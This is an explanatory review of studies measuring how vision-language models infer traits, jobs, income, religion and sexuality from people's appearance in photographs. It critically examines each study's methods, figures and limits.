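Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, measured this in 194 contrastive models. In one of their tests, UrbanCars, models classify cars as city types, such as compacts, or country types, such as pickups. The test's makers pasted the cars onto city or country backgrounds and added an object such as a traffic light or a cow, so some pictures show a city car in a field beside livestock. One large model correctly classified 83.0% of pictures on ImageNet's 1,000-category test, but only 31.2%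 of UrbanCars pictures with the combination of car, background and object it handled worst. Random guessing would give 50%, so the surroundings probably misled the model, although a general preference for one type of car could also have lowered the score.

A better model could ignore the cow and use the shape of the car. An unobservable attribute such as honesty has no equivalent visible feature, so a model that has to answer can use only things like clothes, expression and background.

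Bias amplification means that a link is stronger in a model's output than in its training data. One cause is that models tend to give the most probable answer. Suppose 60% of the people in a model's training pictures of kitchens are women, and the model has to label the sex of a blurred figure at a stove. If the kitchen is its only evidence, "woman" is the most probable answer, so the model will label 100% of such figures as women.

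An association can grow stronger before anyone trains a model. When Mechanical Turk workers compared a man and a woman in the ChaLearn clips, they chose the woman as more open to experience 53.6% of the time. After the choices were converted to scores, Jacques Junior and colleagues found that the woman scored higher in 59.6% of the same pairs. Part of this increase may come from counting a lead of any size as a win, because a slight but steady preference can produce many narrow leads. Even so, ranking the speakers by score puts women ahead more often than the workers did.

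### Whether larger and cleaner datasets would help

Some of these errors come partly from small or dirty datasets, and developers can reduce them by collecting more pictures and removing the bad ones. Across the 194 models that Sarridis and colleagues tested, those trained on more data tended to do better on the worst UrbanCars combination, with a correlation of 0.41. A larger dataset gives a model more chances to train on pictures of pickups in city streets. Model size made almost no difference (0.05).

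More data would not correct the captions in the tattoo example. With ten times as many people captioned in the same way, "musician" would still accompany 5% of one group's pictures and 1% of the other's, and the model would learn the false link more precisely. In the CLIP study, models trained on the largest dataset came closer to strangers' opinions about who looks trustworthy. Girrbach and colleagues also cite two audits that found more social bias in models trained on two billion pairs than in models trained on 400 million. Paying more people to rate the ChaLearn clips would likewise only give a better estimate of the average impression.

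Evidence on whether filtering training data helps is mixed, even for visible attributes. Sarridis and colleagues found that models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars combination, against 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. They attribute the gap to filtering alone, but the models trained on the two datasets also differ in design. A closer comparison uses filtered and unfiltered datasets of about a billion pairs from the same source. Models trained on each averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars. But on a test of hair colour, where the hardest cases are usually blond men, those trained on the filtered set scored 81.1% and those trained on the unfiltered set 52.7%.

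Cleaned datasets also help only if developers use them. In 2021, ImageNet's makers released a version that kept only the 158 person categories. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, checked 65 models in a popular online library and found that one had used the 2021 version and another 24 had used the 2011 version, which ImageNet's website no longer offered.

Cleaning usually means removing captions that are offensive, garbled or unrelated to the picture. The 60 captions that mention musicians in the tattoo example have none of these problems, so cleaning would keep them all. A developer could delete 40 of the 50 from the tattooed group to make the two groups equal, but only after learning that the town has as many musicians without tattoos as with them. The captions don't show this because they leave out 140 of the 200 musicians. Someone would have to ask the people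 in the pictures, then do the same for every other pairing of a look with a word.

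## Which features of appearance change a model's judgement

A model trained on captions and ratings could respond to almost anything in a portrait, including the jacket, the jaw and the lighting. Comparing photographs of different people rarely shows which of these mattered. If a model describes people in suits as richer than people in hooded tops, the reason may be the suits, or it may be that the people wearing them are older or more often photographed in offices. Researchers therefore make counterfactual images, which are versions of one picture that differ in a single feature. They ask a model the same question about each version and measure how much its answers change.

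### Measuring the effect of one feature

*StylisticBias* uses a simple formula for this change. The researchers show a model one picture at a time and ask it to choose between a favourable and an unfavourable word, such as "wealthy" and "poor". They put each question 12 times, using four arrangements of the options and three random seeds, because the order of the options can affect the answer. The share of valid answers that are favourable is the preference score, φ (phi). The effect of an edit is the shift in this score:

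Δᵢ = φᵢ(edited picture) − φᵢ(original picture)

Here i stands for the pair of words. Suppose a model answers "wealthy" 9 times out of 12 for a man's original picture and 3 times out of 12 for a version showing him in a worn jacket. The scores are 0.75 and 0.25, so the shift is −0.50. Averaging the shifts over many faces and word pairs gives the overall effect of worn clothing.

When editing an image shifts a model's answers, the shift doesn't show which answer was right. The method also assumes that the edit changed only the intended feature. Lighting alone changed CLIP's scores in Hausladen and colleagues' 2024 test, so if an editing program adds a jacket and accidentally brightens the face, the shift could come from the brighter face rather than the jacket.

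### Clothes, hair and glasses

For *StylisticBias*, the researchers generated 500 realistic faces with neutral expressions, white backgrounds and no accessories. A second program made about 50 versions of each, changing one feature at a time, for a total of about 25,000 images. The researchers inspected 90% of the images by eye, found 98% of those acceptable and regenerated the others. To save computing time, they tested six open models on only 15,726 images, which covered 34 features. Each model judged every image on 25 pairs of words, answering about 4.7 million questions in total.

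Fifteen of the 34 features accounted for nearly 80% of the total effect, compared with the 44% expected if all had mattered equally. Clothing produced the largest shifts. A full beard on a man and red lipstick on a woman each raised the share of favourable answers by about 7 percentage points, and thick-rimmed glasses raised it by 4 to 5 points. Messy hair and acne each lowered it by about 5 to 7 points. Freckles, moles and hair colour made almost no difference.

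These are the average shifts for five of the nine clothing styles:

| Clothing | Young adults | Middle-aged | Elderly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | +0.085 | +0.126 | +0.163 |
| Smart casual | +0.082 | +0.126 | +0.173 |
| Casual | +0.021 | +0.054 | +0.097 |
| Streetwear | −0.067 | −0.022 | +0.017 |
| Worn or distressed | −0.174 | −0.173 | −0.148 |

The researchers report that worn clothing shifted judgements 1.38 times as much as formal business clothing, ignoring direction. But they compared full-body pictures of the clothes with original pictures that showed only the head and shoulders. Some of each shift may therefore come from the change in framing, which could explain why even casual clothes raised the scores.

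Comparing two full-body pictures avoids this problem because both shifts start from the same original. For young adults, business clothes scored 0.064 above casual clothes, while worn clothes scored 0.195 below them. The main finding still holds, and the difference is larger than the researchers' own figure suggests. The researchers compare this difference to the human tendency to give bad signs more weight than good ones. Alternatively, the models may already have given mostly favourable answers about people in casual clothes, leaving little room for business clothes to improve them.

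Some of the differences between groups could also arise because a score that starts low has more room to rise and less to fall. The models tended to judge elderly and obese faces less favourably before any edit. Business clothes raised the scores of obese faces by 0.167 and those of thin faces by 0.094, while worn clothes lowered the scores of obese faces by 0.137 and those of thin faces by 0.182. Starting scores can't explain every difference, however. Multiple piercings lowered men's scores slightly and raised women's, so the average effect across everyone was close to zero.

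The choice between "stylish" and "unstylish" shifted most, by an average of +0.244, followed by "wealthy" and "poor" at +0.114. Judgements of honesty, loyalty and trustworthiness hardly shifted on average. This could be partly because positive and negative shifts cancelled out, but the shifts were also at least twice as large, regardless of direction, for judgements of status and appearance as for judgements such as honesty.

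The large shift for "stylish" is mostly reasonable. Clothes are direct evidence of style, so a model should answer differently for a torn jacket and an evening suit. Clothes are weaker evidence of wealth, because people of any income can wear an old jacket or own a good suit. The total effect across all 25 judgements mixes reasonable responses with stereotypes, so it is a poor measure of prejudice.

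The models' scores differed more by age and body type than by ethnicity and gender. For each judgement, the researchers calculated each group's average score, then the standard deviation of those averages, to measure how far apart the groups were. Across judgements and models, this averaged 0.075 for age, 0.069 for body type, 0.038 for ethnicity and 0.030 for gender. These figures are less controlled than the clothing results because they compare different faces, not older or heavier versions of the same person. An average over 25 judgements can also hide a large difference on one of them.

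On average across the six models, the edits caused almost no shift in about 68% of comparisons and a shift of at least 0.25, in either direction, in 18%. A small average effect can therefore hide a few large shifts. The models largely agreed on which cues mattered but differed in how strongly they responded. Gemma 4's shifts on status and appearance were 42% smaller than Gemma 3's. The Gemma 4 version tested had fewer active parameters, so size alone can't explain the improvement.

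### Facial shape and character

*Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) tested how models respond to the face itself, which is harder to change than clothing. Its human faces came from earlier research, in which psychologists collected ratings of many faces and used statistics to find the shapes and skin textures that make a face look competent or trustworthy. They then strengthened or weakened those features in computer-generated faces.

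The 13 experiments contained nearly 8,000 trials. In most of them, a model compared two versions of one face and chose, for example, the more competent person. The versions differed by 2, 4 or 6 standard deviations in the relevant features. The "expected" face was the one people would usually choose, and a model choosing at random would pick it half the time.

| Question | Model | All pairs | 6 apart | 4 apart | 2 apart |
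|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | GPT-4o | 87.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% | 70.0% |
| Competence | GPT-5 | 94.3% | 100% | 99.0% | 84.0% |
| Competence | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.7% | 100% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Competence | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0% | 92.5% | 96.0% | 78.5% |
| Trustworthiness | GPT-4o | 72.7% | 97.0% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Serious crimes | GPT-4o | 68.7% | 91.1% | 62.2% | 52.8% |
| Hiring and investment | GPT-4o | 75.2% | 89.4% | 87.8% | 48.3% |
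| Hiring and investment | GPT-5 | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 91.1% |
| Hiring and investment | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 87.0% | 88.3% | 96.1% | 76.7% |
| Hiring and investment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.4% | 100% | 98.9% | 69.5% |

For the crime questions, GPT-4o chose which of two people was more likely to be a serial killer, be arrested for human trafficking, or run a Ponzi scheme. For the hiring and investment questions, it chose which person should become a university president, receive money for a technology company, or manage a retirement portfolio. On questions about related traits, such as laziness and warmth, it chose the expected face about 74% of the time. In 66% of trials with photographs of rhesus macaques, it judged the monkey that people had rated as nicer to be more trustworthy.

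Lehr and colleagues express the size of these effects as odds ratios. For trustworthiness, GPT-4o chose the expected face in 72.7% of trials and the other face in 27.3%, so the odds were about 2.7 to 1, compared with 1 to 1 for random choice. The ratio was 7.2 for competence, 3.0 for hiring and investment, and 2.2 for crime. On the researchers' scale, the effect is large for competence, medium for trustworthiness and hiring, and small for crime.

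The results also depend on how much the faces differ. GPT-4o's 97% for trustworthiness comes from pairs at opposite extremes. When the faces were 2 standard deviations apart, its choices about trustworthiness and crime matched the expected ones no more often than chance. If these features follow a bell curve in the population, about 84% of randomly chosen pairs of people differ by less than that. This limitation applies less to the newer models, because GPT-5 chose the expected face for hiring and investment in 91% of the closest pairs.

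In most experiments, the researchers asked repeatedly about 30 pairs made from ten faces, so the evidence is narrower than the hundreds of answers suggest. They also told the models to go with their instincts when unsure, and dropped crime questions that GPT-4o would not answer in a pilot. Because the models were forced to choose, the results don't show how often they would make such judgements unprompted.

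Lehr and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o exaggerates human bias. They estimate from people's ratings that a person judging competence would choose the expected face about 63% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. When GPT-4o rated faces one at a time on a nine-point scale, the strength of the competence features explained 81% of the variation in its ratings, compared with less than 4% of the variation in people's. But the human ratings came from many people who disagreed with one another, so the comparison mainly shows that one model is more consistent than a crowd. A crowd with the same average preference as GPT-4o would look much less biased because its members have different tastes.

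The design also can't show which part of a face caused a choice, because shape and texture changed together. The competent-looking faces looked more masculine as well, so a preference for them may partly be a preference for men. The article describes the models' inferences as errors, based on earlier research into human judgements. These experiments could not test that, because computer-generated faces have no real traits to check the inferences against.

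### Why trust moves in one study but not the other

Judgements of trustworthiness hardly changed in *StylisticBias*, but GPT-4o clearly preferred trustworthy-looking faces in the study by Lehr and colleagues. These results are compatible because the researchers changed different things. *StylisticBias* mostly changed clothes, hair and accessories and tried to keep the face the same, while Lehr and colleagues changed the facial features that people associate with trust. A model could respond strongly to those features and still judge a person equally trustworthy with or without a cap.

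The questions also differed in whether the model judged each face separately or chose between two. Suppose a model would rate one face at 80 out of 100 for trustworthiness and another at 70, and calls anyone above 50 "trustworthy". If it judges the faces separately, it gives the same answer for both, and the shift is zero. If it has to choose between them, it picks the first face every time. Side-by-side choices can reveal a preference that is too small to change a separate answer, but they also make that preference look stronger than it is. The nine-point ratings show that GPT-4o's competence bias does not depend on comparing faces in pairs, but the researchers did not repeat that check for trustworthiness.

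The choice of model may also matter. *StylisticBias* tested six fairly small open models. Lehr and colleagues tested trustworthiness only on GPT-4o and tested the three newer models on competence, hiring and investment, so their results don't show whether GPT-5 or Claude makes similar judgements about trust.

Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025), in *Beauty and the Bias*, help separate these explanations. They also asked small open models about one person at a time, with two answers to choose from, but they altered the face. They used photographs of 462 people, with identical clothing and neutral expressions, and made a second version of each with a popular beauty filter. At least 25 people rated each image. The raters found 96.1% of the faces more attractive after filtering and none less attractive.

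Seven models then answered 91 questions about each image, covering jobs, traits and conditions. On average, the filter changed a model's answers to 86.2% of the questions by a statistically detectable amount. On 94.8% of the relevant questions, the models showed a halo effect, meaning they more often gave attractive people unrelated good qualities, such as trustworthiness. *Generative AI Exhibits the Attractiveness Halo Effect* (Yonemitsu and Imano, 2026) reports the same pattern for intelligence, trustworthiness and sociability.

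So a change to the face can affect judgements of character even when a small model sees one person at a time. The two studies therefore most likely differ because they changed different features. But the percentages from Gulati and colleagues are shares of questions on which the filter had a detectable effect, and with 462 matched pairs even a small effect can be detectable. The 86.2% figure does not mean that the filter reversed that share of answers. Beauty filters also commonly smooth the skin, which can make a person look younger or healthier, so the filter may have changed more than attractiveness.

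Evidence from another set of faces suggests that the size of the difference also matters. Kramer (2025) showed ChatGPT pairs of faces and asked which person looked more attractive, dominant or trustworthy. According to PsyPost's *ChatGPT's social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds*, ChatGPT's choices matched human ratings for more than 85% of the 360 pairs. Agreement was slightly lower for trustworthiness and dominance, especially when people had rated the two faces similarly. If glasses or a new haircut make only a small difference to how trustworthy a person looks, a test that allows only "trustworthy" or "untrustworthy" could easily miss it. None of these studies shows how much each explanation contributes, which would require showing the same models both kinds of edit in both formats.

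### Race and gender in real photographs

Computer-generated portraits on white backgrounds give researchers control, but they look little like the photographs people upload. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* introduces REFLECT, a test based on 48 real photographs, eight for each of six occupations. An image program, instructed to change the face but not the clothes, pose or background, made ten versions of each photograph, one for each combination of five racial appearances and two genders. The 480 resulting images include, for example, ten with the same doctor's coat and room but different faces.

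When prompted to predict society's judgements, even stereotyped ones, in side-by-side comparisons, the models usually chose men as the higher earners and women as more comfortable to ask for directions. The income choices were often extreme. When Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two groups, it chose the favoured group as the higher earners about 93% of the time on average, compared with about 68% for the question about directions.

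The researchers asked about each pair twice, swapping the order, and kept only consistent answers. They discarded 19% of all comparisons and 35% of those about directions, mostly because a model refused to judge. The percentages above therefore exclude many refusals.

Further tests used one picture at a time. When models chose a salary bracket, they gave men higher brackets than women on average, and white people higher brackets than most other groups. The results for education were less consistent. GPT-5 tended to choose men as better educated in the paired comparisons, but rated women as better educated on average when it judged single pictures. The single-picture prompt also dropped the request to predict society's views, so either that or the switch from pairs to single pictures could explain the reversal.

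REFLECT's salary task was closer to a real decision, asking models to act as hiring managers and recommend a salary based on a portrait, an occupation and a short biography. The task paired every portrait with each of 50 biographies for its occupation, making 24,000 combinations. Llama 3.2's recommended salaries showed a statistically significant difference by race across the six occupations, but those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no significant overall difference by race or gender.

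Opposite effects in different occupations can cancel out, so the researchers also tested each occupation separately. With 18 such tests per model, about one should have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. GPT-5 had one, Gemini had six and Llama had eleven. There is therefore little sign here that race or gender systematically changed GPT-5's recommended salaries. By contrast, it almost always chose the more competent-looking face in the hiring and investment questions, where it had no biography and had to choose between two people. A model with relevant evidence may rely less on the face, but this comparison can't show that a biography removes the bias, because the features tested also differed.

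In these results, the effects of ethnicity and gender vary more than the small averages in *StylisticBias* suggest. A group difference can be large for income, reverse for approachability and disappear in an average over many questions. Background also matters. The researchers compared Gemini's answers to the salary question on the edited photographs with its answers on Huang and colleagues' ordinary ones. On a scale where zero means that a group received the same mix of answers as everyone else, Black people scored 19.4 in the ordinary photographs and 3.9 in the edited ones. The drop is consistent with much of the original difference coming from clothes and settings, although the two sets also contain different people and occupations.

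Edits can be imperfect even when they start from real photographs. In 12% of the versions, the expression differed from the usual one for that photograph, but leaving those out barely changed the ranking of groups in the question about directions. The researchers also remade the versions of 12 photographs with a second image program and compared the direction of the gaps within each occupation. For Gemini's salary answers, the gender gap had the same direction with both programs in only three of the six occupations. Claims about a single occupation may therefore depend on which program made the faces, though models responded to race and gender with both programs.

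### The colour of the picture

The colour of a picture may affect how a model describes the person in it. In *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) generated 18,360 images of people in 102 occupations. They made white, red and blue versions of each scene for every combination of two genders and six racial groups. Averaged over the whole picture, the red and blue versions differed from the white one by no more than about 5% in any colour channel.

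The researchers then gave eight open models the open-ended prompt "Describe this person objectively." They used a language program to turn each description into a vector and measured how far it pointed towards words for competence, such as "capable" and "intelligent", and words for warmth, such as "friendly" and "sincere". For all eight models, descriptions of red pictures scored higher on competence and lower on warmth than descriptions of blue ones.

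Eight models with between 7 and 124 billion parameters agreed, so the result is unlikely to be an accident. Choi and colleagues suggest that the models learned human associations, such as red with determination and blue with calm. But a description of a person in a blue shirt will often contain the word "blue", and that word may move the vector towards warmth or away from competence. In that case, the stereotype would come from the scoring program, because the model would only have described a visible colour.

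The results for gender give another reason to doubt the scores. For seven of the eight models, descriptions of women scored higher on competence than descriptions of men. Yet the words most closely linked with women in this analysis included "graceful", "elegant" and "beauty", while those linked with men included "intellectual" and "responsibility". A person reading the two lists would probably not conclude that the models had described the women as more competent. To help show whether the models judged the person differently or only described a different shirt, researchers could remove colour words from the descriptions before scoring them and ask people to rate a sample.

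## Jobs, hobbies and beliefs that models invent for people in pictures

When asked for a plain description, image models mostly describe clothes, objects and surroundings. Huang and colleagues had six models describe each of their 700 photographs 16 times, then looked for words that appeared unusually often for one gender or racial group. GPT-4o's distinctive words for women include "blouse" and "blazer", and its words for white people include "pasta" and "barrister". These words are weak evidence of prejudice, because they probably reflect which cooks and lawyers turned up in the image searches that supplied the photographs.

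Some words that look like guesses about belief may have a similar explanation. The researchers note that "muslim" appeared only in descriptions of Middle Eastern people, but "hijab" and "headscarf" are among the most distinctive words for the same group, so many of these photographs contained good evidence of religion. Some photographs also showed famous people. Gemini 1.5 Pro's lists contain the surnames of the basketball players Joel Embiid and Dirk Nowitzki, whom the model probably recognised or identified from their shirts.

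### Guesses about money, politics and religion

Two open models, LLaVA 1.6 and Llama 3.2, answered the multiple-choice questions about income, education, politics and religion that the OpenAI and Google models almost always declined. The researchers measured how much the mix of answers differed between groups, on a scale where zero means no difference. These are the average scores for the two genders and the five racial groups:

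| Attribute | LLaVA, gender | LLaVA, race | Llama, gender | Llama, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 7.6 | 7.8 | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| Education | 11.4 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| Politics | 5.9 | 12.5 | 0.8 | 22.1 |
| Religion | 0.3 | 101.8 | 0.7 | 75.7 |

Race affected the models' guesses about religion far more than their other guesses. LLaVA in particular assigned religions according to people's apparent ethnicity. Ancestry and religion are linked, so some of these guesses were probably right. But the only options were Islam, Christianity, Hinduism and Buddhism, so any answer about an atheist or a Jewish person had to be wrong.

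LLaVA also tended to give men higher incomes than women. Each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, so the gap can't be due to the men having better-paid occupations. It could still come partly from differences in age or dress.

In another test, the researchers showed the models two people with the same occupation and asked whether the first was more educated than the second. They then swapped the pictures and reworded the question so that a consistent model would reverse its yes-or-no answer. GPT-4o gave the same answer both times for all 70 pairs, so it never consistently ranked one person above the other. LLaVA consistently ranked 15 pairs. On income, GPT-4o again ranked none consistently, and Gemini ranked five.

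### Who enjoys an activity and who struggles with it

A photograph of someone painting is fair evidence that the person paints, but much weaker evidence that they enjoy it or are good at it. *VIGNETTE* (Raj, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how three open models make such inferences, using generated pictures of people doing 75 activities, including cooking, programming and gaming. The models saw two people side by side and had to choose which one enjoyed the activity, hated it, was better at it or was struggling with it.

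The models often chose older and disabled people as having difficulty, and rarely chose athletic or healthy people. They also chose Black and Asian people more often than white people. The pattern also applied to followers of religions other than Christianity, most strongly in tasks such as gardening and fixing things.

The answers also depended on who else was in the picture. The models were more likely to say that an Indian or Vietnamese person was struggling when the other person looked Western. Some of this is inevitable, since the same person can compare well with one person and badly with another. But the answers about Western-looking people didn't change in this way, so the use of comparisons alone doesn't explain the result.

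The pictures may explain some of these results. If the image generator had learned the same stereotypes, it could have drawn an elderly programmer looking confused, and a model that noticed the confusion would be describing the picture correctly. Human checkers examined a tenth of the individual images for the right identity, the right activity and any ambiguity, but they did not check whether everyone looked equally skilled. The models also often failed to recognise some activities, including painting, plumbing and praying, so some of their answers about enjoyment or difficulty may have been guesses about the wrong activity.

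### Choosing a job and giving a reason

In *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models*, Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2026) gave five small open models 420 cropped photographs of faces and a list of 32 occupations. The list included "homemaker", "musician" and "criminal" but no "cannot tell" option, and the researchers prompted the models to select a label "despite the limited context". They did not know anyone's real job, so they could compare labels across groups but could not count errors.

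The labels "homemaker" and "social worker" went mostly to women, and "criminal" and "business owner" mostly to men. Indian women received "homemaker" and "social worker" more often than women of any other race.

In some trials the models had to explain their choice. Two LLaVA models took a man's dreadlocks as a sign that he was a musician, and the larger one added that his open mouth might mean he was singing. Qwen2.5-VL-3B labelled a person in a turban a criminal, and its explanation was that certain criminal gangs wear turbans. Other explanations relied on better evidence. One model chose "police officer" for a man and cited his uniform, and another chose "musician" for a person speaking into a microphone.

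A model's explanation can also leave out the cue that mattered. Qwen2.5-VL-3B labelled a smiling man an engineer, with the explanation that his smile suggested a friendly and confident professional. It labelled a smiling woman a homemaker, with the explanation that people often associate smiling with homemakers who look after their families. Since both people were smiling, something else must account for the different labels, most likely apparent gender, which neither explanation mentions.

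Desai and colleagues compared the labels with and without explanations to see whether reasoning reduced the bias. Overall, the same occupations still went mostly to women or mostly to men. The highest counts for "homemaker", "criminal" and "business owner" fell, while the highest count for "social worker" rose. The count for "criminal" across the five models fell from 8 to 5, but each prompt produced about 2,100 labels, so a change of three could easily be chance.

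The design also makes this a poor test of reasoning, because the prompt required the label before the explanation. The request for an explanation might have changed the label slightly, but the explanation itself could only justify a label that was already written.

A better test would have the models reason before they choose. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested models that do this, but only on text. It found that reasoning can add to social bias, but that the models performed worse with reasoning turned off. So there is little reason to assume that a model will stereotype people less because it gives reasons.

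### Sketches of people edited to look gay or straight

A model that refuses to guess a trait from someone's appearance may still use stereotypes about that trait in another task. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked models from OpenAI and Google whether the people in 150 computer-generated faces were gay or straight. Both consistently refused, typically replying that appearance can't show a person's sexual orientation. When shown two faces and asked which person was more likely to be gay, the OpenAI model refused 91% of the time and Google's Gemini 92%.

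The researchers then asked the models to edit 1,002 computer-generated faces, requesting eight versions of each that combined "gay" or "straight" with "Asian", "Black", "Hispanic" or "White". In a pilot, the models had added rainbow pins and romantic partners, so the final prompt ruled out flags, symbols and extra people. Gemini refused only 5 of 8,016 requests. The OpenAI model still refused about 24% of requests after five attempts, and it refused "gay" versions more often than "straight" ones. It sometimes refused a request and then complied when the researchers repeated it word for word.

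A model could comply without using a stereotype by making the same kinds of edits whether the prompt said "gay" or "straight". To test whether the models did this, Datta and colleagues trained classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, to tell the two sets of images apart. The classifiers correctly sorted 83% to 84% of Gemini's images and 87% to 88% of the OpenAI model's. As a check, the researchers split the "gay" images into two random halves and trained classifiers to tell those apart, then did the same with the "straight" images. These classifiers were right 50% to 53% of the time, about as often as random guessing.

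An accuracy of 88% means the OpenAI model drew "gay" and "straight" people in consistently different ways. These figures do not measure how well anyone can detect sexual orientation, because the people in the images don't exist and the "correct" answer is only the word the researchers put in the prompt.

Most of the difference was in the faces. When the researchers cropped out the background, accuracy was still 85%. The two versions also differed in how wide and how open the mouth was, so they repeated the test on images with less extreme mouth positions. Accuracy fell to 72%, which suggests that expression explains only part of the difference. A separate analysis estimated how much each part of the face contributed to a classifier's decisions. Hair accounted for about 49% of the total in faces that looked female, compared with 22% to 27% in faces that looked male. The researchers connect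 this to an old stereotype that lesbians have short hair.

Next, the researchers gave the edited images to the two companies' models without mentioning the edits. They began the prompt with "Imagine this person as a fictional character in a novel" and requested three to five sentences on the character's profession, personality, hobbies and everyday habits. The models wrote 28,472 sketches. Jobs in fashion, clothing and theatre were more common in sketches based on the "gay" images, and contact sports in those based on the "straight" ones. The models disproportionately described men edited to look gay as jewellery designers or fashion stylists, and women edited to look straight as nurses.

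The researchers found these jobs by comparing how often each one appeared in the two sets of sketches. This can reveal a clear pattern in jobs that are rare overall. If "jewellery designer" appeared in 30 of the 14,000 sketches in one set and 3 in the other, it would be ten times as common in the first set, but more than 99% of the sketches in both sets wouldn't mention it. One published sketch, based on an image edited to look Hispanic and gay, matches none of the stereotypes above. It describes a man named Javier who organises environmental clean-ups, plays the guitar and runs on local trails.

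The most important limit is that the researchers asked for fiction, where a character needs some job and no choice is false. The sketches therefore show which associations the models use when they are free to invent. They don't show whether the models would tell a user that a real stranger works in fashion, or how often ordinary requests lead to such claims.

The edits may also have changed people's clothes. If Gemini put a man in an expensive patterned jacket, a model could describe him as a fashion stylist because of the jacket rather than his face. The researchers cropped the images only for the classifiers, so the sketches don't show how much came from faces and how much from styling.

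Datta and colleagues argue that refusals can hide stereotypes that remain in a model. The edited images support this better than the sketches do. Declining to state a fact about someone and then writing a story about them is consistent, and a careful person might do both. But a model can't make a face "look gay" without relying on some association between being gay and looking a certain way. Once flags and partners are ruled out, that association has to involve features such as hair, skin and expression.

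The researchers found a similar pattern when they replaced sexual orientation with a criminal record. Their first prompt led the OpenAI model to add police placards and mugshot backgrounds, which made the two sets easy to tell apart. After the researchers prohibited these additions, classifiers still distinguished "criminal" from "innocent" versions with 77% accuracy for Gemini and 86% for the OpenAI model, though the results varied considerably between runs.

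The main experiments took place in December 2025 and January 2026, on models that are no longer the newest. Informal repeats up to the end of August 2026 gave similar results. But by March 2026, the web version of OpenAI's chatbot had stopped making these edits, while Gemini's still made them.

### Stories about someone who isn't in the picture

The novel prompt told the models to base a character on the person shown. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) instead attached a real photograph of a face, presented it as a picture of the user, and asked for a story about an imaginary person. If the model ignored the user's looks, the mix of characters would be the same for men and women and for people of different races.

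None of the 20 models tested refused to write a story. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did refuse between 81% and 100% of questions from four earlier tests, most of which asked directly about the people shown, and GPT-5 refused between 49% and 97%. But the photographs affected the stories of all 20 models. Male users were more likely to get a story about a mechanic, and female users one about a nurse. Stories for white users featured lawyers more often, and stories for Black users featured health workers more often.

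The researchers scored each model from 0, where every group gets the same mix of characters, to 100. GPT-5 scored 14.5 for gender and 16.8 for race. Averaged over gender and race, the four commercial models scored 19.0 and the 16 open models scored 29.3. A model that ignored the photographs would probably still score above zero. If only one story in a thousand is about a beekeeper, that story has to be in either the men's group or the women's, so the two mixes will differ. Chance could therefore account for part of a low score, but it poorly explains differences that repeatedly match familiar stereotypes.

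The photograph's influence may also be indirect. A model might give a woman a female main character and then make the character a nurse because she is female. The stereotype would then be about the character, and the photograph would matter only because it influenced the character's gender. The researchers left the characters' gender out of the score because many users would welcome a main character of their own gender, but they did not separate the choice of gender from the choice of job.

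Hirota and colleagues also asked models to explain college-level terms, again with a photograph attached. A model that adjusts its explanation to the photograph is inferring the user's knowledge from their appearance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations of physics terms tended to be more technical for white users than for others. The effect was much smaller than in the stories, with an average score of 4.7 across all models. This is probably because an explanation of linear algebra leaves less room for invention.

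### Profiles invented on purpose

Sometimes researchers want a model to invent details about a person's life. For *A Systematic Benchmark for Evaluating Multimodal Personalized Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Lhim and Park (2026) built a test called MPRBench from pictures of 50 objects and 69 people, including footballers and celebrities. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro several pictures of each person and told it to estimate the person's hobbies, or to "generate" them if that was not possible. They also encouraged it to go beyond the picture when describing habits, giving the example of a person who always prays before sitting down at a desk.

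One resulting profile describes Alaric, a mechanical engineer in Philadelphia who comes from Bengaluru. Gemini wrote that he is empathetic and determined, and that he likes chess, crime documentaries and long, quiet drives at night. The researchers assigned his birthplace, job and home at random from lists.

MPRBench tests whether an assistant can use personal information that it already has, not whether it can work out someone's hobbies. Out of context, though, the prompt looks like an instruction to produce ungrounded inferences, which are claims about a person that nothing in the supplied picture or text justifies. In one question, the model gets a picture of a man called Ivor with several dishes and has to predict which he will choose next. To answer, it has to find Ivor in the picture and look up his tastes in the profile.

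For this purpose, the profiles have to be consistent but don't have to be true. Human checkers looked for contradictions, such as a food that appeared as both a favourite and a dislike. Kim and colleagues write that they used synthetic details instead of real biographies to protect people's privacy. It would therefore be unfair to count Alaric's chess as a mistake about the man in the photograph, or to treat the profiles as evidence of what Gemini does when it isn't told to invent details.

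Basing the profiles partly on appearance may weaken the test. For example, the profile of Saul, a footballer, lists athletic training gear and football kit among his favourite clothes. A model could guess this from a picture of him in his kit, without reading the profile, and get credit for using personal information. The researchers avoided this problem for jobs by assigning them at random.

The profiles could also mislead someone who reused them without knowing their source. They pair pictures of real people with a "hobby" field that doesn't show whether the person supplied the answer or Gemini made it up. A model trained on such profiles as factual data would learn Gemini's guesses.

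*SocialPersona* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify people's real interests, using the social media histories of 171 people and 2,597 interests that human reviewers had verified. The models had posts, pictures and dates to work from, far more evidence than a single portrait provides. They could identify broad areas of interest but did worse on specific and recent interests.

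## Studies claiming that faces reveal sexuality, politics and personality

If liberals and conservatives look slightly different on average, a model can guess a stranger's politics from a plain portrait more accurately than chance. Several research groups have tested for such differences by comparing a program's guesses with what people said about themselves, and they report accuracy clearly above chance. Critics mostly accept the reported accuracy, but they dispute whether the information comes from the face itself or from other aspects of the photograph, and how much it reveals about any one person.

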